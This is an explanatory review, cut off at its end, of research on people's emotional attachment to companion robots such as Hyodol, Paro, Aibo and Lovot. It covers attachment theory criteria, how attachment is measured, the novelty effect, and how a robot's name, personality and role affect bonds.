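# Emotional attachment to social robots and the risk of dependence: the roles of identity, narrative and continuity

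## Companion robots and why people treat them as social beings

Companion robots are designed to keep people company. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone in Yongin, South Korea, has one called Hyodol, a soft talking doll with pigtails and a pink gingham dress. Her municipality provided it. Bang has little contact with her daughter and became severely depressed after back surgery. The doll greets her when she comes home, sings to her, reminds her to eat and take her medicine, and tells her it loves her. Bang says she prefers the doll to people because people have hurt her and the doll never does (AFP, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, Geo News, 2026).

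Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company behind the Hyodol doll, planned for this kind of response. She interviewed older people, wrote scripts from what they said, and gave the doll the character of a grandchild who needs looking after, because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody depends on them. The doll asks its owner to pat its head or share a snack. When the owner returns from an errand, it complains that it has waited all day.

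Owners of companion robots give them names, confide in them and sometimes mourn them. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, notes that people have even named, decorated and mourned their robot vacuum cleaners, which have no social purpose. Psychologists and roboticists have studied these bonds since the 1990s, but they disagree about how deep the bonds are, whether they relieve loneliness and when they start to do harm.

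### Social robots and companion robots

Researchers have no agreed definition of a social robot. *What Makes a Robot Social?* (Henschel, Laban and Cross, 2021) draws on a review of the definitions that one robotics journal published between 2009 and 2015. Most of them included a physical body, at least some autonomy, and behaviour towards people that onlookers interpret as social. This last trait depends on the onlooker as much as on the machine. Some scholars would also include software such as chatbots, but according to *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI*, most scientific definitions require a body.

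Here a social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people through social cues such as speech, gaze, gesture or touch. A companion robot is a social robot whose main purpose is company or comfort. Companion robots come as animals, as child-like figures and as household objects, and a handful of them account for much of the research and most of the news coverage:

- Paro is a furry baby harp seal from Japan with large eyes. It does not talk. Its designers wanted people to feel the affection they would feel for a young animal, and care staff use it mainly with people who have dementia, as *Reducing Patient Loneliness With Artificial Agents* describes.
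- Aibo is Sony's robot dog. Sony made the first series from 1999 to 2006 and sold more than 150,000, according to *From AIBO to robosphere*; the name resembles the Japanese word for companion. The current model dates from 2018 and has cameras, microphones and touch sensors on its head, back and chin.
- Lovot, from the Japanese company Groove X, is a warm, fabric-covered robot on wheels that seeks to be held. It resembles no particular animal and speaks no words.
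- Moxie was a talking robot that coached children in social and emotional skills, until its American maker, Embodied, ran out of money in late 2024.
- ElliQ is a lamp-like desktop device with a separate screen, for older people in the United States. It starts conversations itself, offers games and news, checks on its owner's health and suggests calling family.
- Hyodol, Bang's doll, has the form of a seven-year-old. Its maker counts about 14,500 in use in South Korea. 구 (2026), in *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*, reports that 185 local governments have adopted it since the first pilots in 2019, but with only some 500 dolls between them, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the company's.
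- The Familiar is a furry four-legged prototype that Colin Angle, former head of the robot vacuum company iRobot, showed in New York in May 2026. Its makers intend it to learn the routines and moods of a household and to develop a personality in response. They expect to sell it from 2027, so for now these abilities rest on their word.

Companion robots tend to be modelled on animals or invented creatures partly to avoid disappointing users. A human shape leads people to expect human abilities, and Henschel and colleagues argue that robots disappoint less when their appearance sets lower expectations. They cite interviews with people who had lived with Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, for eight months to more than three years. These owners had expected conversation but got one question and one answer at a time, much as with a smart speaker.

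Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have largely removed that limit. Older talking robots could use only the lines and branches their programmers had written. A robot with a language model can respond to a remark nobody foresaw and carry a topic through many turns. Hyodol now uses ChatGPT for open conversation and Kim's scripts for set moments such as the greeting at the door. The new robots also have weaknesses. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews in which 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka discussed one such robot. The participants liked the prospect of company, but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow talk, privacy, and the robot taking the place of human contact.

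### Computers as social actors

Before robots could hold a conversation, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people are polite to computers. In their 1994 experiment, a desktop computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each group. People judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. The students behaved as if this held for the computer too, although it had no face, voice or name and never referred to itself as "I".

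Nass and Byron Reeves built a general theory, known as "computers are social actors", on results of this kind. They argued that for almost all of human evolution only living things produced rich social behaviour, so the brain responds to social cues automatically, whatever their source. They distinguished this reflex from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious and effortful belief that the thing has human qualities. They also held that the reflex is universal and does not diminish with experience.

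A later replication did not support that last claim. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them. A computer that commented on someone's performance was strange in the early 1990s but no longer so thirty years later. Alternatively, today's participants may assume that all computers share data, in which case they might have been equally polite to both machines. Politeness is also only one of the social habits that the original researchers tested.

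There is similar doubt about robots. *One size fits all?*, from 2026, adapted for robots a task that measures small acts of consideration between people. Participants did not show robots the consideration that people show one another, even after the researchers changed the setting and materials to suit robots. But the politeness experiment had deliberately removed all humanlike cues, while a doll that calls its owner "Grandma" has many. The failed replication therefore counts against the idea that people automatically respond socially to any interactive machine, but leaves open how they respond to one with a face, a voice and a character. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that some people find ElliQ's unprompted remarks rude or patronising, which suggests that they judge it by social standards.

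### Why people anthropomorphise

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) distinguishes it from humanlikeness, which is a property of the design, such as a robot's eyes. In the paper's example, a robot backs away when someone approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened and another that it is politely making room, though both saw the same movement. Either can also occur without the other, as when people see intentions in a plain machine or see none in an elaborate android.

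The most widely used explanation of when people attribute human qualities to things is the three-factor theory that the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2007. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* applies it to machines. The first factor is available knowledge. People know much more about being human than about being anything else, so they think first of human motives when an unfamiliar thing acts, especially if it looks or sounds human. The second is the wish to understand and predict. An owner who thinks "it wants attention" can predict well enough what Hyodol will do next without knowing anything about software. The third is the need for company. People who lack social connection look for it around them and may find it in things.

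On this account, Bang's doll is very easy to anthropomorphise. It looks like a child, talks like a grandchild and acts unprompted, and its owner is often alone. The theory also implies that anthropomorphism can weaken. Phillips and de Visser expect people to attribute fewer human qualities to robots as they learn how they work, though some people are far more inclined to anthropomorphise than others and will probably remain so.

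The evidence only partly supports the third factor. In a sample of 217 adults, *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* found that lonelier people currently anthropomorphised more (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, where 0 would mean no relation). But people with more social ties also scored higher on anthropomorphism overall (0.29), the opposite of what we would expect if people anthropomorphised simply to make up for a lack of company. The second result came mostly from what participants recalled of their childhood. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that loneliness causes people to anthropomorphise machines.

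### What a body adds

If a language model can supply the conversation, there must be some other reason to build a physical robot. One possible reason is that people enjoy its physical presence. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* cites earlier experiments in which people found a physically present robot more enjoyable than a virtual version of it.

*LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024) compared a small robot, a text chatbot that used the same language model (GPT-3.5), and ordinary worksheets. For 15 days, 38 university students, split into three groups, used one of these to do exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. General psychological distress fell significantly in the robot and worksheet groups, but not in the chatbot group. Anxiety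 also dropped significantly from the start to the end of a session on more days with the robot than with the chatbot and worksheets combined.

This favours the robot over the chatbot, but it does not show how much the robot's body contributed. Voice may account for some of the gap, since the robot spoke its replies and the chatbot only displayed them. The groups were small, with about a dozen students each. Paper-style worksheets with no agent also significantly reduced distress over the whole period.

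Later work suggests that touch and shared space matter more than simply having a body. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) cites findings that a physical robot felt more socially present when people could touch it, and that this advantage disappeared or even reversed when they could not. This may help explain why so many companion robots are soft. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies with older people, found somewhat larger effects on loneliness for robots than for agents without bodies, though it treats this comparison as exploratory. Strong feelings do not require a body, however, since people also call chatbots their friends and grieve when a company withdraws them.

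### Measuring loneliness

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer social contact than one wants. About 42% of South Korean households consist of one person, but this figure does not measure loneliness, since many people who live alone are content and people who live with others can be lonely. A robot can also keep someone occupied for an afternoon without making them less lonely.

Most robot studies measure loneliness with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. Version 3 has 20 questions, such as how often the person feels alone, answered from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scores for the nine questions about the absence of loneliness, then add up all 20. Totals run from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean more loneliness. The scale has no clinical cut-off, but *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms* gives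 bands that researchers have proposed: 20 to 34 is low, 35 to 49 moderate, 50 to 64 moderately high, and 65 to 80 high.

A drop of three points can therefore be statistically significant and still leave a person in the same band. There are also shorter versions, such as the three-question Japanese form in *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, which covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, and is scored from 3 to 12. A three-point change on that form is a third of the range, so results from different versions need converting before anyone compares them.

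### The novelty effect

People tend to be enthusiastic about a new robot, but this often fades within weeks. Researchers call this the novelty effect. Heyselaar cites studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In a three-week chatbot study, people rated their artificial friend as less likeable and less intimate with each conversation.

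*The robot that stayed* summarises two field trials from the 2000s that followed children for longer. In one, Sony's small humanoid QRIO spent several hours a day in a toddlers' playroom. After about two months it was no longer the centre of attention, despite dance routines meant to keep it interesting. In the other, a nine-week trial at a Japanese elementary school, spontaneous play with a humanoid robot also declined, but by the eighth week the pupils were treating it as an ordinary member of the class and had made an information board about its character. Less excitement can mean either that people have lost interest or that they have got used to having the robot around, and counting interactions does not distinguish between the two.

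Attachment, in the psychologist's sense, is a lasting bond to one particular figure, so short studies can hardly show whether people form one with a robot. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a review in which only 5 of 96 human-robot studies had each user meet the robot more than once. Even a longer trial may end too soon. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, which ran ten sessions over five weeks, notes that its participants may still have been in the honeymoon period.

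Much longer studies exist, but they are small. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who kept the robot RoBoHoN at home. They enjoyed talking to it, and four of the five wanted to continue when the study ended. Their scores on standard psychological scales did not consistently improve.

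## What counts as attachment to a robot

Psychologists reserve the word attachment for the kind of close bond an infant has with a parent. Robot researchers often use it for any warm feeling towards a machine. People plainly become attached to robots in this looser sense, but nobody has yet shown that anyone does in the stricter one, largely because researchers have rarely run the tests needed to find out.

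### Attachment theory

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby set out attachment theory in 1969, and Imran Khan and Elisabeth Blagrove summarise it in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026). Bowlby described attachment as a control system, like a thermostat. A child keeps track of whether a protective adult is within reach. If the adult leaves, or the child is frightened, tired, ill, hungry, in pain or somewhere unfamiliar, the child cries, follows or clings until it feels safe again. He first thought the system's goal was physical closeness. Most psychologists now think it is felt security, the sense that the adult will be there if needed.

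Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist, tested these ideas on one-year-olds. In her procedure, the Strange Situation, a mother leaves her child in an unfamiliar room and then returns. In 1989 Ainsworth listed five features of what she called an affectional bond:

1. The bond persists. A few weeks of excitement about a new robot would not qualify.
2. It is a bond to one particular figure, and no other figure will do instead. Someone who would happily swap her Hyodol doll for another one does not have this kind of bond with it.
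3. It matters emotionally.
4. The person wants to be near the figure or in contact with it.
5. Separation against the person's will causes distress.

An affectional bond becomes an attachment only if it also provides security. The person must turn to the figure for comfort when distressed (the safe haven) and draw enough confidence from it to explore (the secure base). Bang Chun-ja, who says she prefers her Hyodol to people, may well have an affectional bond with it. To be attached in Ainsworth's sense, she would also have to seek out the doll when frightened or in pain, and be bolder in the rest of her life because she has it.

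Security is a separate criterion because people do not get it from everyone they are close to. Khan and Blagrove cite studies in which adults relied on the same few people for both comfort and confidence, but felt close to and confided in a wider group. An owner may therefore tell a robot secrets without being attached to it.

Psychologists later extended the theory to adult couples, and they usually work with four features: safe haven, secure base, seeking closeness and distress at separation. They also distinguish attachment styles. Anxious people try to stay as close as possible to their attachment figures, avoidant people seek little closeness, and secure people fall between the two. A style describes how someone tends to behave in close relationships, so it does not show whether that person is attached to a given robot.

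### Liking, companionship and other ties

People can like or trust a robot within minutes, and might feel the same about any other robot of that model. A 2012 study of children by Belpaeme and colleagues has the phrase "building social bonds" in its title, and it measured the bond with one multiple-choice question about how close the child felt to the robot. Khan and Blagrove point out that the children who answered "acquaintance" or "stranger" had mostly seen the robot malfunction, so the question may have measured how well the robot worked.

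Companionship is closer to attachment but does not require security. Banks and Li (2026), whose review Khan and Blagrove discuss, define companionship with a machine as a coordinated connection that develops over time, feels good and has value for its own sake. A robot that is pleasant to spend time with could meet that definition without being an attachment figure, the one a person turns to when distressed. Children seem to recognise the difference. Rabb, Law and colleagues, in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), cite a 2012 experiment with 9- to 15-year-olds who had just met the humanoid robot Robovie. Asked about imagined situations, 84% said they would spend time with it if they were lonely, but only 55% said they would go to it for comfort if they were sad.

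People also have feelings for celebrities and television characters who do not know them. Psychologists call these ties parasocial. Rabb and colleagues describe experiments in which people felt less lonely after thinking about a favourite programme or character. A bond with a robot is similarly one-sided, although the robot responds to its owner.

A relationship can be one-sided and still be an attachment. Infants' attachment to their parents is the original case, and infants give no protection in return. Religious belief is a harder case, since believers may turn to God for both comfort and courage. Khan and Blagrove cite the psychologist Pehr Granqvist and colleagues for the view that such relationships meet the criteria for attachment. Rabb and colleagues quote Granqvist's suggestion that "attachment-like" might be a better term.

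Fondness for possessions has had the most influence on how robot researchers use the word "attachment". In a 2004 book on design, Donald Norman described attachment to everyday things as the sum of the emotional episodes a person has had with them. Researchers adopted this definition for robots, and Weiss and colleagues used it in 2009 to study attachment to the robot dog Aibo among people who met it in a shopping mall. On Norman's definition, people can be attached to an armchair without needing it for comfort. But some objects do give comfort. In later experiments that Rabb and colleagues describe, people scored higher on attachment to objects after researchers prompted them to think about how unreliable other people can be, probably because objects are always there.

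Many companion robots also put the owner in the role of a parent. Hyodol asks for attention, and Lovot seeks to be held. In Bowlby's theory, the attached person is the one who receives protection, so looking after a robot is caregiving rather than attachment. An owner can do it lovingly for years without the robot serving as a safe haven. Rabb and colleagues leave caregiving out of their framework for this reason, but note that caregiving and attachment can occur together, as they do with pets.

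### The dispute over the word

Rabb and colleagues call all these ties attachment and place them on a spectrum from weak to strong. At the strong end, a person regularly seeks out the figure when distressed, often gets comfort and security from it, and may suffer badly if they lose it. At the weak end, only some of the four features are present, or all of them are faint. Norman's fondness for objects counts as weak attachment.

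Rabb and colleagues place a robot on the spectrum by dividing the two functions, secure base and safe haven, into parts. A secure base can meet physical needs, supply knowledge, connect the person with others and be reliably available. A safe haven can soothe the body or the mind. A history of shared experience can strengthen both. Rabb and colleagues also distinguish what a robot could provide from what people actually get from it.

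Of the robots Rabb and colleagues considered in 2021, Paro came closest to the strong end. The seal is soft, soothing and always available, and it gets care-home residents talking to one another, but it cannot fetch anything or answer a question. Residents spent more time in the area where Paro was, though they may have come for each other's company. The Roomba vacuum cleaner is useful and always at hand but cannot comfort anyone, so it belongs nearer the weak end. Rabb and colleagues also expected talking robots to seem shallow after a while because the robots could not produce anything new. This part of the assessment is now out of date, since that limitation is much less true of robots with language models.

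The same four researchers soon argued for a stricter use of the word "attachment". In *Examining attachment to robots*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022) weighed benefits such as companionship against risks such as deception and one-sided bonds. They recommended reserving the word for ties with all four features and thinking about relationships with robots in other terms. Their two papers differ about the label more than about the facts, since they did not find robots that clearly provide all four features in either.

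In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon (2025) prefer to treat attachment to robots as a spectrum. They define it as an emotional bond that arises through prolonged interaction, a unique robot identity and effective communication. They avoid a strict definition because it would exclude weak ties from research, and most ties to robots are weak but may still affect how satisfied people are with a robot and how much they use it.

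This definition makes it hard to study how identity or continuity contributes to a bond. Its three elements, prolonged interaction, unique identity and communication, are the factors associated with higher scores in the studies that Mitchell and Jeon reviewed, so they may be causes of attachment. If attachment requires a unique identity by definition, no experiment can test whether identity produces it. Khan and Blagrove object instead that the definition only partly matches Ainsworth's criteria. Prolonged interaction roughly matches her criterion of persistence, and unique identity matches her criterion of a particular figure, but communication matches none of her criteria. The definition also omits emotional significance, the wish for closeness, distress at separation and security.

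### Four questions instead of one scale

Khan and Blagrove reject a single scale of attachment from weak to strong, because research on people and other animals suggests that the parts of a bond depend on separate mechanisms and need not rise and fall together. A care-home resident might grow calmer with any Paro on her lap, while an Aibo owner might insist on keeping his own robot but never turn to it when upset. It would make little sense to ask which of them is more attached. Khan and Blagrove agree with Mitchell and Jeon that weak ties deserve study, but would give those ties their own names.

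They propose four questions about one person and one robot:

1. Is there a tie at all? The tie must outlast the first few weeks of novelty. The person must seek contact voluntarily, report that the tie matters, and show distress at a real interruption.
2. Is the tie selective? The person must prefer this robot to an equivalent one, ideally an identical unit with which they have no history.
3. What does the robot regulate? Its presence must measurably change the person's emotional or bodily state, for example by dampening the response to stress.
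4. Does the robot provide security? The person must seek it out under stress, or explore more confidently when it is available.

The first, second and fourth questions have three possible answers: met, not met and not tested. "Not tested" prevents readers from mistaking an experiment that nobody ran for one that failed. The combination of answers gives one of six classifications:

| Classification | Is there a tie? | Is it selective? | Does the robot regulate the person's state? | Does it provide security? |
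|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Affective social bond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| Affiliative preference | Yes | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| Affectional tie | Yes | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Non-specific regulation | Not required | Not established | Yes | Not established |
| No relationship to classify | Not established | – | – | – |

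In this scheme, an affective social bond is a tie in which one particular partner helps regulate a person's emotions and bodily state. It is a different kind of relationship from attachment and does not rank below it.

An experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, whose paper has "safe haven" in its title, shows how the questions can be applied. Families had a robot at home for seven days. The children then went through a separation and reunion, as infants do in the Strange Situation, with the robot nearby. The researchers recorded the children's heart activity and how long they touched the robot. The children touched it significantly more during the separation.

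On the first question, seven days is too short to show that a tie outlasts the novelty. The study did not test the second, because the children had no other robot to choose. The answer to the third is yes, since the heart measurements gave evidence of an effect on the body. On the fourth, the children sought the robot under stress, as people do with a safe haven. But a safe haven is a particular figure, and without a second robot nobody can tell whether the children wanted this robot or would have clung to any similar one. Khan and Blagrove therefore count security as not tested and classify the result as non-specific regulation. To test security fully, they would add a matching robot and vary whether each child's own robot was available.

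Khan and Blagrove apply their first question inconsistently. They credit a group of families with an affectional tie because 18 out of 19 still had their robot four years after a six-month trial, although nobody had tested whether an interruption would distress them. Yet they classify a five-month study of toddlers with a robot as showing no relationship, partly because it did not assess distress. They acknowledge relaxing their standards for this exercise, but still found that none of the studies they classified showed an attachment or an affective social bond. None of the studies with the best physiological evidence were among those with the best evidence of a lasting relationship.

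### How researchers measure attachment

Mitchell and Jeon searched five databases for studies from 2009 to 2024 and narrowed 3,772 records to 30 studies. The field has no agreed definition of attachment, so they also searched for bonds, rapport, friendship and companionship. Their results therefore combine several kinds of relationship.

All 30 studies relied on self-reports. Nine also took an objective measurement, such as facial expressions or time spent touching the robot. Seventeen studies took place in laboratories and only eight in homes. Sixteen finished within a day, and the other 14 lasted between four days and four months.

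Researchers adapted many of their questionnaires from work on other relationships, including some from research on friendship, romantic love and the rapport between customers and staff. Three studies adapted scales for pet owners, two used a scale for attachment to consumer products, and eight used original or unvalidated measures. In 2013, Kim and colleagues used the product scale in a study that asked 60 adults to treat a humanoid robot either as their caregiver or as something in their care. Participants reported more attachment to the robot when it was the caregiver, as Bowlby might have predicted, but the scale was not designed to measure whether the robot served as a safe haven or a secure base.

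Borrowed scales can also fail to measure affection. In another 2013 study, 16 students built their own robots over two months. The students reported growing fond of the robots and disliked having to take them apart. However, their scores on an adapted pet-attachment scale did not correlate significantly with their overall affection for the robots.

Other studies asked people to rate a robot's warmth, friendliness or cuddliness. Mitchell and Jeon note that such ratings measure things associated with attachment, not attachment itself. They also find that existing measures often leave out the safe haven, the secure base and distress at separation. Scores in these studies nearly always rose, over time or after the researchers changed the robot's behaviour. Mitchell and Jeon warn that journals tend to publish positive results, so the pattern may look more consistent than it is.

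Newer questionnaires have not solved the problem. Khan and Blagrove describe two that share the name AI Attachment Scale but measure different sets of factors. One measures whether people feel they have a secure base, but researchers would still need to observe whether those people explore more when the AI is available. In a 2025 study of chatbots rather than robots, reported by Neuroscience News, Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University applied attachment theory to people's relationships with AI. Their scale measures anxiety and avoidance towards AI, which are dimensions of attachment style, so a high score does not establish that someone is attached to a particular chatbot.

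### Studies that come closer to the criteria

A few experiments have tested parts of attachment more directly. Psychologists think that people come to rely on those who respond to their needs, and Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues (2016), in *What robots can teach us about intimacy*, tested whether this extends to robots. In two experiments, with 102 and 74 young adults, participants told a robot called Travis about a personal event. Travis did not look human, but it could nod and sway, and its replies appeared as text. Its gestures and replies were responsive for only some of the participants. According to Mitchell and Jeon, people found the responsive robot more sociable and competent, approached it more and wanted its company more. Responsiveness may therefore help an attachment to begin, but each experiment lasted less than a day, so neither could show that an attachment had formed.

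Manor and colleagues (2022) studied security directly. Each of their 36 participants met one of three versions of an object-like robot. The secure version's gestures imitated a supportive attachment figure, the insecure version was unresponsive, and the third served as a baseline. The researchers then interviewed the participants and gave them a word-recognition task, in which people decide as fast as they can whether strings of letters are real words. Quick reactions to certain words can reveal which ideas are already on someone's mind. Mitchell and Jeon report that people found the secure robot attentive, supportive and trustworthy, and that it gave them a sense of security. This comes closer to Ainsworth's last criterion than most studies do. But an attachment figure is someone a person has learned to return to, and these participants had known the robot for less than a day.

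*A Study of Objective Evaluation Indicator Based on Robot Activity Logs* (Takada, Ichino and Hayashi, 2023) compared what 259 Lovot owners said about their attachment with what their robots had recorded. Owners who rated their attachment higher also tended to hold their Lovot more and call it by name more often. Hugging looked especially promising as an objective sign of attachment. Unlike questionnaires, logs let researchers follow a bond for months without repeatedly asking owners about it.

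The logs mainly record the wish for closeness, though. They show that owners hug their robot, but not that they would refuse an identical one. It is also impossible to tell from a count of hugs whether the owner was upset or simply passing. The ratings that matched the logs came from an adapted pet-bonding scale, which did not test security either. Khan and Blagrove classify the result as an affectional tie. Two of the three researchers have a stake in the result, because Takada works for Lovot's maker and Hayashi founded the company.

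Hormone levels are evidence of attachment that does not depend on what owners report. In *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships* (2023), Lovot owners spent 15 minutes with their own robot, and non-owners spent the same time with one the researchers supplied. The owners behaved more affectionately and had higher baseline levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Living with a Lovot may raise oxytocin, or people with more oxytocin may be more likely to buy one. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell in both groups, as Khan and Blagrove note, so contact calmed even people who had no history with the robot.

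Khan and Blagrove suggest testing directly whether a robot acts as a secure base by adapting a test that researchers already use with dogs and their owners. A person works on a very hard or unsolvable puzzle in several sessions: without their robot, with the robot present but silent, with the robot encouraging them, and with an unfamiliar robot of the same kind. If the person's own robot is a secure base, they should persist longer when it is present, even if it is silent, but the unfamiliar robot should not have this effect. Besides the robots and the puzzle, the test would need only a camera, and no hormone samples.

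Distress at separation is harder to test, because researchers have to take the robot away from someone who may depend on it. Khan and Blagrove advise against doing this to children, care-home residents or older adults who need assistance. Many companion robots are meant for these people. Evidence about their distress will have to come from separations that happen anyway, when a robot breaks down or its maker shuts off the service.

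## Identity: what makes one robot irreplaceable to its owner

By Ainsworth's criteria, a person is attached to a robot only if an identical one could not replace it. This is a demanding test for companion robots because they are mass-produced. Every new Hyodol doll has the same face and grandchild-like manner, so these features cannot explain why an owner would want her own doll back. Yet most experiments on robot identity have changed the robot's name, personality or role, and very few have tested whether people would refuse a replacement.

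### Three meanings of identity

Robot identity means the features that make a robot a recognisable individual, such as its name, personality, role and history. Researchers use the word for at least three different things:

- A character. Hyodol is a seven-year-old grandchild who complains about being left alone. Thousands of dolls share this character.
- A particular object. Only one of those dolls is the one that Bang Chun-ja's municipality gave her.
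- A part of the owner. The consumer researcher Russell Belk argued in 1988 that people come to treat some possessions as part of who they are, which he called the extended self.

The most detailed guidance for designers is mainly about character. In *Designing Artificial Identity* (2026), Bransky, Sweetser and colleagues define an artificial identity as a combination of what designers intend, what users project onto the machine and what people perceive in it, so designers control only part of it. Five of the framework's twelve principles apply to the individual robot, which should be recognisable, behave consistently, stay the same over time, remember, and have lasting goals. Three apply to a robot in a group, which should signal which group it belongs to, fit in socially and have a clear role. The other four concern society and require the design to be benevolent, openly artificial, socially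 just and transparent.

Bransky and colleagues call these principles preliminary. They drew them from earlier research and refined them in discussion among themselves. They had little earlier work to build on, as a 2023 review they cite found only ten conference papers on human-robot interaction that were explicitly about identity. They also warn that changes to a robot's name, voice or behaviour may confuse people who rely on stability, such as children and older adults, and can provoke anger or grief.

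### Names and personalities

An experiment by Chung in 2023 tested the effect of character most directly. According to Mitchell and Jeon, it compared a small humanoid robot called Pibo with and without an identity. Children aged 6 to 8 took part over four days, eight in person and 45 online. They reported a more positive connection with the robot that had an identity. The questions, taken from a questionnaire on rapport between customers and staff, covered how enjoyable the interaction was and how personal the connection felt. The answers do not show that a child would have turned down another Pibo with the same identity.

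It is also unclear which part of the identity mattered. *Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion* (Lym, Son and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 50 children used the same model of robot at home. A two-and-a-half-minute video introduced the robot, Pibo, as an "Earth doctor" who lives in the metaverse, has no friends on Earth and hopes the child will be the first. The video thus combined a name, an occupation, a backstory and an offer of friendship. After four days, 92% of the children were satisfied, but every family saw the video, so the study cannot show how much the identity contributed.

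In *Effects of Anthropomorphizing Robots by Naming Them*, Tanaka, Kanoh and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of naming alone. They were developing a robot that rides with older drivers and reviews the journey with them at home, and they hoped that drivers who were attached to it would take its advice more readily. Sixty adults met the robot in a laboratory. One group met it without a name, a second was given its name, and a third was given its name and also addressed it by that name. Mitchell and Jeon report no significant differences between the groups in attachment or willingness to accept the robot's help. When the robot had no name, people who felt more attached to it were also more willing to accept its help, but Tanaka and colleagues found that naming weakened this link.

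The session lasted less than a day, so a name might still matter to someone who uses the robot for months. In a follow-up, *The Effect of Adding Japanese Honorifics When Naming a Driving-Review Robot* (2024), people repeatedly reviewed their driving with the robot. Adding "-kun" or "-chan" to its name, as people do for children and close friends, affected their impressions of it. The researchers think this may encourage people to keep using the robot, but continued use is not the same as attachment.

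Outside the laboratory, naming a robot may be more a result of fondness than a cause of it. *Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action* (You and Robert, 2018) describes a 2012 study of a robot that delivered snacks in an office. Staff named and dressed it after they had accepted it as part of their workplace. In a 2023 study by Mollen and colleagues, 14 adults spent six weeks at home with BlockBot, a 12-centimetre cube that could not move or speak. Its display showed a simple smiley face, awake or asleep depending on whether it was charging. Mitchell and Jeon report that people named it, gave it a gender and came to treat it as a companion. The participants had to supply its character themselves, since its designers had given it almost none. The study had no comparison group, and its evidence consists of the pictures and messages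 that participants sent the researchers.

The evidence for personality is slightly better over longer periods. In 2018, Engler and colleagues gave the crew of a seven-week simulated Mars mission two versions of Pleo, an animal-like robot, one passive and one aggressive. Bonding scores rose for the aggressive robot and fell for the passive one, so a robot may not need to be pleasant to hold people's interest. But the questionnaire had not been validated, and the aggressive robot's scores may have risen simply because it did more.

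Mitchell and Jeon list 12 studies in which identity was associated with higher attachment-related scores. However, they define identity broadly enough to include neediness, vulnerability and team membership, and the list does not include Tanaka's null result. The evidence that a distinct character strengthens bonds is therefore weaker than it seems from the number of studies.

### Needy robots and caring robots

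A robot's role is part of its character, and two experiments on roles appear to conflict. In one, people responded better to a robot that needed looking after, while in the other they were more attached to a robot that looked after them.

In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions* (2012), Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues drew on research with infants to program Aibo, a robot dog, to explore a children's play mat. New sights raised an internal measure of arousal, and when this rose too high the robot called for attention until someone calmed it. In a museum, 21 adults aged 19 to 60 met a needy version that often called for help and an independent version that rarely did. The adults gave the needy robot more care, showed more positive emotion with it and preferred it.

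In *Caregiving role in human-robot interaction* (2013), Kim and colleagues staged an eye examination in which students played the patient and the robot played the eye doctor, or the other way round. According to Penn State's *Robot mom would beat robot butler popularity contest*, the students were more satisfied with the relationship when they thought they got more out of it, and the caregiving robot had more social presence, meaning it seemed more like a real person.

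The results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons and measured different outcomes. In the museum, everyone looked after an Aibo, and the experiment tested whether they would do more for a needier one. Kim's experiment compared giving care with receiving it. Hiolle's team recorded touching, behaviour on video and enjoyment, while Kim's team used the product-attachment scale. A needy robot can therefore receive a lot of care without becoming a safe haven.

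Neither experiment shows that roles make a robot irreplaceable. The museum visitors preferred needy behavior, and might have been equally happy with a different Aibo that behaved the same way. An eye doctor also differs from a patient in status and expertise, so the students may have been responding to competence as much as to care.

Later studies have not settled which role works better over time. In 2017, Sundar and colleagues introduced 51 people with an average age of 81 to a household robot, presented as either a companion or an assistant. Mitchell and Jeon report that participants generally found the companion more socially attractive. In a six-week classroom study in 2023, students gave a robot higher attachment scores when it behaved like a pet in need of attention. The study measured attachment with a questionnaire about pets, which may favour a pet-like robot regardless of how people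 feel about it. Hyodol combines the roles by asking for a pat on the head and reminding its owner to take her medicine. None of these experiments compared a combined role with either role alone.

### One particular machine

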